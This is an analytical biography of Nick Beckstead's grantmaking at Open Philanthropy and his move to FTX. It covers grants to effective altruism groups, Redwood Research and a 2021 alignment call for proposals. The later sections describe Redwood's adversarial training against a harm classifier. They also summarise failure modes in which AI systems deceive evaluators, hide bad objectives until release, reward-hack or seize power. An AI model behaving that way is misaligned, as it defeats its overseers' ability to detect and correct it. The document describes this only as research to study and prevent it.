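The Centre for Effective Altruism counted 2,430 members at the start of 2017 and 848 new ones by about 18 December, a total of 3,278. To reach 3,500, another 222 would have had to join in the last two weeks of the year. Only 171 had joined in all of December 2016, a record at the time. The total almost certainly fell in the lowest range, which Beckstead had given a 7% chance.

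The Brier score, one measure of such a forecast's accuracy, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. Beckstead's forecast scores 0.93² + 0.71² + 0.17² + 0.05², or about 1.40. Someone who knew nothing and gave each range 25% would have scored 0.75. The Brier score doesn't measure how close the total came to 3,500, but the forecast still scores slightly worse than the equal split on a version that gives credit for near misses, at 0.92 against 0.88.

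One bad score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. The Centre also stopped emphasising recruitment and began presenting the pledge as a serious lifelong commitment that people should consider carefully. Membership grew by 35%, compared with 58% over the same period of 2016. Beckstead had predicted membership growth when he and the Centre were both coming to care less about it, so the shortfall is weak evidence that the grant failed. It does show how hard it was to hold the Centre to a target set in advance.

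The other forecasts are harder to score because only Beckstead and a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, could say whether they came true. Beckstead gave a 70% chance that he would consider the 2017 conferences better run than those of 2016, and Cotra was to judge whether the Centre's support for student groups had improved.

### 80,000 Hours and the rule of three sums

80,000 Hours gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,125,000 in general support for the organization, and Beckstead again led the investigation (Open Philanthropy, 2017). 80,000 Hours planned to hire about four people, raise salaries by roughly 30% and spend more on marketing. It could spend $375,000 of the marketing money in the second year only if the first year's results were good.

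80,000 Hours measured its success in "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". Its staff scored changes in people's career plans as 0.1, 1 or 10, where 1 meant that they expected the change to do about as much good as a Giving What We Can pledge. By the end of November 2016 they had counted about 1,500 points since the organisation's founding in 2011, around 900 of them in 2016. The average cost was about £472 per point.

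Beckstead was fairly confident that at least half of these points represented something meaningful and valuable. If only half did, the cost per meaningful point would double to £944, which would still be cheap if a point was worth a lifetime pledge. He broadly agreed with the scores of 1, but would have rated the 10s somewhat higher and the 0.1s somewhat lower. He was unsure whether further spending would achieve as much per pound as past spending had.

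His investigation also raised doubts about how much credit 80,000 Hours deserved. Some people would have made similar changes at about the same time because of other parts of the movement, and Open Philanthropy thought 80,000 Hours had understated this. Many of its biggest successes seemed to come from personal networking, which would be hard to expand. Open Philanthropy also found some of its documents "salesy". Beckstead had followed the organisation for years and spot-checked its records, but 80,000 Hours had supplied those records itself. The evidence that it was influencing careers is stronger than the evidence for any particular cost per plan change.

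Open Philanthropy fixed the next grant in advance by a rule. At the start of 2018 it would recommend the smallest of three sums:

1. $1.25 million;
2. the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017;
3. the amount it needed to bring its bank balance to $3.75 million.

The first sum capped Open Philanthropy's spending. The second kept it from giving more than all other donors combined, and the third kept 80,000 Hours from building up reserves. Open Philanthropy expected the resulting grant to be between $750,000 and $1.25 million.

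The renewal grant was $510,000. Beckstead investigated it with his colleague Nicole Ross, and Open Philanthropy reported that the second sum was the smallest. Other donors had therefore given about $510,000, roughly half of the approximately $1 million that 80,000 Hours had raised in the year to February 2017. Under the rule, each dollar that other donors held back also reduced Open Philanthropy's grant by a dollar. Donors may have given less because they had lost confidence, or because they saw a large new funder and decided their money was more useful elsewhere, as the Centre had predicted of its own donors, but the rule did not distinguish between these reasons.

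### The Global Priorities Institute

Beckstead investigated two Open Philanthropy grants to the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which studied questions in philosophy and economics that matter to people trying to do as much good as possible. The Centre for Effective Altruism had helped set up the institute, and Hilary Greaves was its director. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* describes the first grant, made in February 2018. An addition in August 2019 brought it to £2,410,953, or about $3.1 million, over five years. It paid for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further £2,391,333, or about $3.3 million, over four years.

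These grants were closer to Beckstead's dissertation than anything else he funded. Greaves was one of the philosophers who took up his thesis, so the grants supported scholars developing his idea. His own work on it gave him unusual knowledge of the subject and a reason to overrate its importance. Open Philanthropy published almost no reasoning for either grant. It continued to support the institute without him, and lists three more grants in 2022 and 2023, worth about $7.9 million together.

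### The two donor funds

In early 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism launched EA Funds, a website where donors could pool their money and let an expert decide how to spend it. While working at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead also managed two of the four funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund.

By July 2018 each fund had made a single grant. The first, which held more than $1 million, had given about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research groups. The second, which held almost $600,000, had given about $83,000 to EA Sweden. Donors complained that the money sat idle and earned no interest, that nobody had published a schedule, and that the website had led them to expect grants to new organisations that Open Philanthropy was unlikely to fund.

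Beckstead had told donors in April that he was a few months behind his own unpublished schedule. He said that he lacked the time to vet small new projects and that badly vetted ones could do harm, for instance by representing important ideas poorly or by continuing after they had failed and crowding out better ones. He later said he regretted the wording about new organisations.

That summer he gave out all the money available to him. The recipients were MIRI, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality (which runs workshops on reasoning) and Founders Pledge (which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity). This dealt with the delay but not the other complaint, since donors could easily have picked most of these organisations themselves. One anonymous critic objected that donors got only a paragraph and four bullet points to explain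 more than $1 million in grants. In a separate exchange about what a new manager would need, however, one donor who had worked at the Centre was grateful to have left such choices to Beckstead, whose full-time job was judging these organisations.

Beckstead announced in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds* that he was stepping down from both funds, as he had proposed to the Centre in April. He had meant to use them for grants he could not make through Open Philanthropy. He found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's spending in these areas grew so quickly. He wrote that he had instead wanted to make his Open Philanthropy grants on effective altruism and catastrophic risks larger, but couldn't. Others there were limiting the size of the grants he investigated, which is useful evidence about how much authority he had.

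The Centre accepted part of the blame. It had put other projects first, and even the fund managers could not easily check how much money they held. It began to display each fund's balance and planned to replace single managers with committees that had more time. It also withdrew its original claim that the funds would greatly improve on the average donor's choices. It worried that drawing managers only from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell left too little variety of opinion. By April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) was taking open applications, choosing grants by independent votes and discussion, and publishing its reasons.

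### A trustee investigating his own charity

Beckstead was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism while he investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to it. 80,000 Hours was then part of the Centre, so he helped to govern both organisations. The Centre disclosed his position when it announced the $2.5 million. Wiblin, who worked at 80,000 Hours, introduced him to listeners as "in a sense" his boss. Open Philanthropy did not mention his trusteeship in the main text of its page on either grant.

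A trustee must look after the charity, while a grant investigator must ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere, so Beckstead's roles could conflict even if he gained nothing personally. He was also to judge whether the Centre's conferences had improved, which meant assessing the work of managers his own board oversaw. The donor funds added to the problem because he used them to support the same two organisations. One reader who commented on the Centre's announcement calculated that 22% of the money paid out through EA Funds had gone to organisations affiliated with the Centre. The reader also remarked that British charities would rarely let one person hand out such large sums without a board vote.

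In his defence, few people knew these organisations well, and a trustee sees accounts and staff problems that an outsider may miss. Colleagues at Open Philanthropy had to approve the grants, and the published reservations were blunt. The rule for the 80,000 Hours renewal also left him almost no room to favour the organisation when the sum was set.

A trustee's inside knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a much weaker reason to have them lead the investigation. A colleague without ties to the Centre could have interviewed Beckstead and reached a separate view. There is no evidence that the conflict changed the outcome of any grant. But readers have little chance of finding such evidence when a funder chooses which reasons to publish, so they have to rely more on the investigator's independence.

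### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

By 2019 Open Philanthropy no longer relied on a single program officer to set the size of many of its largest grants in this area. It described the new method in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*. A small group of staff and outside advisers read material from the organisations being considered for grants and met to discuss it. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations.

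Averaging gives weight to strong individual opinions. If three members would give an organisation $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, the average is $3 million, but the most a majority would support is $2 million. Open Philanthropy wanted to keep this effect because it looks for risky grants that may succeed spectacularly, and consensus decisions tend to rule those out.

Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it had struggled to decide how much each organisation should get, and felt it was not providing enough oversight given how much of their funding it supplied. It also thought that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations had gone deeper than they had. That should have been a warning to anyone who gave to the Centre or 80,000 Hours because Open Philanthropy had checked them.

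Open Philanthropy did not name the committee's members. Beckstead was an obvious candidate, but it is not established that he served, so the committee's grants cannot be credited to him. Two of the sums below come from copies of grant pages on Longterm Wiki, *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2019)* and *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*.

| Recipient | Date | Sum | Source |
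|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | February 2019, increased in November | $2,652,500 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2019 | $2,756,250 | Longterm Wiki |
| 80,000 Hours | After February 2019 | $3,457,284 | Open Philanthropy |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 | Open Philanthropy |
| Global Priorities Institute | April 2020 | $3,298,715 | Open Philanthropy |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2020 | $450,000 | Longterm Wiki |
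| Centre for Effective Altruism (two grants) | After January 2020 | $7,500,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The total is about $27.8 million. MIRI's 2019 award came on top of the $1.25 million a year it was already receiving under the 2017 grant, and roughly doubled its annual support. The 2020 award was almost three times the size of the 2019 award. Open Philanthropy's only explanation for either increase was that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgments had set the figure. It used nearly the same words for the other recipients. The committee brought more people into each decision, but Open Philanthropy published less of its reasoning than it had on its 2016 and 2017 grant pages.

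Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022, three months after Beckstead left, and gave its work to two teams.

### From community grants to catastrophic risks

In 2017 Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on effective altruism. By July 2018 his title was program officer for global catastrophic risks. According to an undated biography from later in his time there, he created the programmes in scientific research and effective altruism and oversaw "a substantial part" of the research and grantmaking on catastrophic risks. It is unclear when he took on this wider role.

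Claire Zabel was leading some of the community grants by 2020. Open Philanthropy names her as the investigator of two grants that year, in February and September, for the Centre's Longtermist Project Incubator. She later joined Beckstead on the board of the Centre's parent charity, so the overlap between funder and recipient continued after he moved on to other work.

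## Alignment research grants in 2021 and the move to FTX

In his last year at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead worked on two large commitments to AI alignment research. One was general support for a new organisation, Redwood Research. The other was a call for proposals open to anyone, whether they worked at a university, at a company or alone.

### The Redwood Research grants

Redwood is a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that started in 2021. Nate Thomas, its chief executive, said the plan was to collect project ideas from alignment researchers across the field, hire people to carry them out, and give those people managers and support. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers on the 2016 MIRI grant, proposed one of the original projects and sat on Redwood's board.

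Thomas thought an organisation devoted to alignment could more easily stay on the central problems than a company laboratory or a university could. He estimated that the whole field had very roughly 100 people and guessed that another 30 to 100 would join if the right institutions existed. On that view, a grant to Redwood would enlarge the field as well as pay for research, much like Beckstead's grants to the effective altruism community.

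Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood, worth $9,420,000 in total, and named Beckstead as the investigator. The total was almost 19 times the first MIRI grant, for which Open Philanthropy had published reviews of the research and a long account of its doubts. It published three sentences about the Redwood grants, which gave the total, described Redwood as a new institution working on alignment to reduce global catastrophic risks, and noted that the grants belonged to its AI programme. It did not explain why Redwood needed this much, why the money came in four parts or what would count as success.

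A new organisation has few results to review, so the case for funding it probably depended on its founders and their plans. Outsiders cannot tell what Beckstead thought of either.

### Redwood's first project

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) described Redwood's attempt to build a system that would never make a certain kind of mistake. Most alignment experiments had aimed at good average behaviour, but a single failure by a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

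They practised on a harmless task. The system read three sentences of a story and had to add one more in which no character got hurt. One language model proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, scored each for signs of injury and rejected any above a threshold. The system failed whenever the classifier let an injury through.

To make failures rarer, the researchers used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training it on them. Contractors first wrote such examples by hand. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased them to produce thousands more. In the last round, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

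Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final version of the classifier as the first. Their average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. Raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, even when the threshold was so strict that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

On ordinary text, though, the extra training made no visible difference. The first and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious sentences in a test set of about 100,000. At that rate, a system that screened 100 million sentences would let through about 2,000 injurious ones, although two failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Redwood's staff conceded later in 2022 that they had fallen well short of their aim.

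Redwood moved on to interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Its researchers developed causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of what a network is doing. Thomas considered this their most significant work as of 2023. Redwood also ran courses for people entering the field and a large shared office called Constellation.

### Criticism of the funding

In spring 2023 a group of anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood. By then Redwood had received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy, roughly half of it in 2022, after Beckstead had left. The critics estimated that Redwood had about $14 million to spend, counting smaller donors and leaving out the cost of Constellation. They thought it could have produced research of the same quality and quantity for $4 million to $8 million over two years.

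They blamed a shortage of senior machine learning researchers and a habit of expanding projects before the research plan was clear. They found the first project's failure unsurprising, since hundreds of researchers had failed for almost a decade to make models robust against this sort of attack. They argued that a young organisation should get smaller grants until it has a record beyond its founders' reputation.

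The critics also suspected that Open Philanthropy was too close to Redwood to judge it fairly. One of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board, many of its staff worked at Constellation, and people at the two organisations had personal relationships. One reader replied that taking a board seat is a responsible way for a funder to watch its money. That is a fair defence of the seat, but not of the personal ties, which raise the same problem as Beckstead's trusteeship of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

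In his reply, Thomas agreed that Redwood produced too little research and called growing too fast its most important error. He wrote that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had raised this concern with him several times, and that he now thought he had been wrong to press on. He denied that Redwood had not understood earlier work, saying that his staff had reviewed it and consulted experts before they began. He also expected most of Redwood's value to come in later years, when it would get more research out of each dollar.

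Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood and had also advised on the MIRI grant, thought the critics were relying on hindsight, since almost any ambitious project can be made to look doomed after it fails. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but should have noticed much sooner that its methods were not working.

Thomas's admission is good evidence that Redwood received money faster than it could use it well. It is weaker evidence that the grants were a mistake, because the critics would also have to show that Open Philanthropy could have funded better research elsewhere, and in 2021 it had more money for this field than good places to spend it. Karnofsky's and Cotra's warnings show that people at Open Philanthropy saw the danger of fast growth, but it is unknown whether Beckstead saw it when he recommended the grants.

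### The view of AI risk behind the 2021 call

Beckstead ran the call for proposals with his colleague Asya Bergal. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, the two set out their own view of the danger and warned that it might not represent Open Philanthropy as a whole. It is the clearest statement of what Beckstead thought about alignment at the end of his time there. The argument has four steps:

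1. Later this century, AI systems could plausibly do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people.
2. Systems more capable than humans might acquire undesirable objectives and pursue and hold on to power in ways nobody intended, so that humans lose most or all of their influence over the future.
3. It may be hard to build powerful systems whose objectives we can be highly certain about. If it is cheaper or quicker to build systems without that certainty, companies and armed forces will have reasons to use those instead.
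4. Research that makes the trustworthy kind easier to build would therefore reduce the risk.

The argument leaves out the other danger he had described to Wiblin, the misuse of AI by a small group.

Beckstead and Bergal focused on large neural networks that learn from human evaluators, who reward the behaviour they want. They listed four ways this training might fail. The simplest is inadequate feedback. If a system writes a million lines of software or plans a national budget, its evaluators may be unable to tell whether the work is good. In the second, the system understands its evaluators well enough to deceive them, and during training it does things that look good but have bad consequences.

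The other two failures appear only after training. In competent misgeneralization, a system behaves well throughout training, then keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong objective in new surroundings. For example, a robot that learned to fetch tools in a workshop where every tool was red might skilfully fetch red objects everywhere else. In deceptive misgeneralization, a system with bad objectives behaves perfectly throughout training because that is its best chance of being released into the world, where it can pursue those objectives.

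Better evaluators could in principle catch a system that misbehaves subtly in training, but not one that misbehaves only after training, because there would be no bad behavior to detect. This is a reason to fund methods for examining a system's internals as well as methods for judging its behavior.

### Four research directions

The first direction was measuring and forecasting risks. Beckstead and Bergal wanted to know how particular failures change as systems improve, and whether some might appear suddenly and leave little time to react. One such failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. A suitable project might train increasingly large models on the same task and record when they begin reward hacking.

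The second, techniques for enhancing human feedback, dealt with work that is too hard or slow for people to evaluate without help. For example, a researcher might train one model to point out errors in another model's summary of a long book, so that a person could grade the summary without reading the book.

The third research area was interpretability, where applicants could try to translate small structures in a network into algorithms that people understand, or study single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Beckstead and Bergal hoped this work would reveal a system's bad objectives before situations arose that triggered them. They were particularly interested in methods that might work on larger models.

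The fourth direction was truthful and honest AI. A truthful system avoids saying false things, while an honest one accurately reports what it believes. A system that repeats a falsehood it absorbed from its training data is therefore honest but not truthful. Applicants might build a test that measures one quality separately from the other. An honest system could also help its evaluators give feedback by telling them what its actions would lead to.

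Specialists wrote the detailed descriptions. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), which Bergal posted under the name abergal, lists her and Beckstead as co-authors of three descriptions, with Steinhardt on measuring risks, Cotra on human feedback and the researcher Owain Evans on truthful AI. Christopher Olah, another of the advisers on the MIRI grant, wrote the fourth, on interpretability, but the two organisers posted it for him and only their names appear on it. Beckstead's name on all four is therefore better evidence that he helped choose the research directions than that he wrote about them.

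### From draft to awards

In August 2021 Beckstead and Bergal asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, to comment on an incomplete draft. By then Open Philanthropy was unlikely to add or drop a research direction, but it was open to other changes. One reader asked whether a later call would cover research that did not involve deep learning. The answer was that this call was "an experiment for us" and that nobody yet knew whether there would be more.

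In the draft, Open Philanthropy had capped each award at $750,000 and set a deadline of 1 December. By the time the call opened on 28 October, Open Philanthropy had raised the cap to $1 million over up to two years and moved the deadline to 10 January 2022. It later extended the deadline to 17 January.

Applicants had two to five pages to describe their project, what they hoped to learn and how that would reduce the risk. Open Philanthropy advised them to spend most of the space on the first two, but said it would examine the third critically. The awards were not renewable, though the best researchers might be invited to apply for larger ones. Each recipient had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months, which it was not required to publish.

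Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter's *Four technical topics for which Open Phil is soliciting grant proposals* that he liked all four directions.

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022, five months after Beckstead left. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy put the total at $15,700,072. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives $16,604,737, as of May 2025, and has one extra recipient, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. The 24 recipients now listed fall into these groups:

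| Direction | Recipients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dan Klein (Berkeley) |
| Enhancing human feedback | 7 | Samuel Bowman (New York University), Greg Durrett (Texas) |
| Interpretability | 6 | David Bau (Northeastern), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | Michael Wellman (Michigan), David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago) |
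| Other | 1 | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

If the list is complete, the average award was about $690,000. All the recipients worked at universities or similar institutes except Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI. Redwood, by contrast, had hired almost entirely from the effective altruism movement. Because the call for proposals focused on deep learning, Open Philanthropy had far more academics to choose from than it had for MIRI's kind of research. Only two awards went to measuring and forecasting risks, the research direction meant to show which dangers deserved attention first.

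Beckstead helped decide what the call for proposals would fund, but he left before the first ones were due, so his former colleagues chose the recipients. They did not settle how much to rely on universities. Steinhardt complained in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was still passing over some excellent academics, and attributed this to a bias against academia.

The experiment led to a larger call in 2025. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on it over five months, roughly 2.4 times the eventual total for the first call, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. The new call covered 21 research areas instead of four.

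### The move to FTX

Beckstead left Open Philanthropy in November 2021 to become chief executive of the FTX Foundation and run its Future Fund. He is not known to have publicly explained the move. The new post gave him more control over large sums, which may have appealed to him after the limits on his grants at Open Philanthropy, but this is a guess. In March 2022 FTX announced plans to give $1 billion through the Future Fund.

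It is unclear whether any one person took over Beckstead's work. Claire Zabel was already leading some of the community grants, and Bergal had worked with him on the call for proposals. By spring 2023, Cotra had taken on much of the technical AI grantmaking.

Beckstead and the rest of the Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX collapsed. They wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Redwood never received the $6.6 million it had been promised. Beckstead now leads the Secure AI Project, which he co-founded. It sponsored SB 53, California's law on how AI companies manage catastrophic risks (Tom Steyer's campaign, 2026, *Secure AI Project endorses Tom Steyer for governor*).
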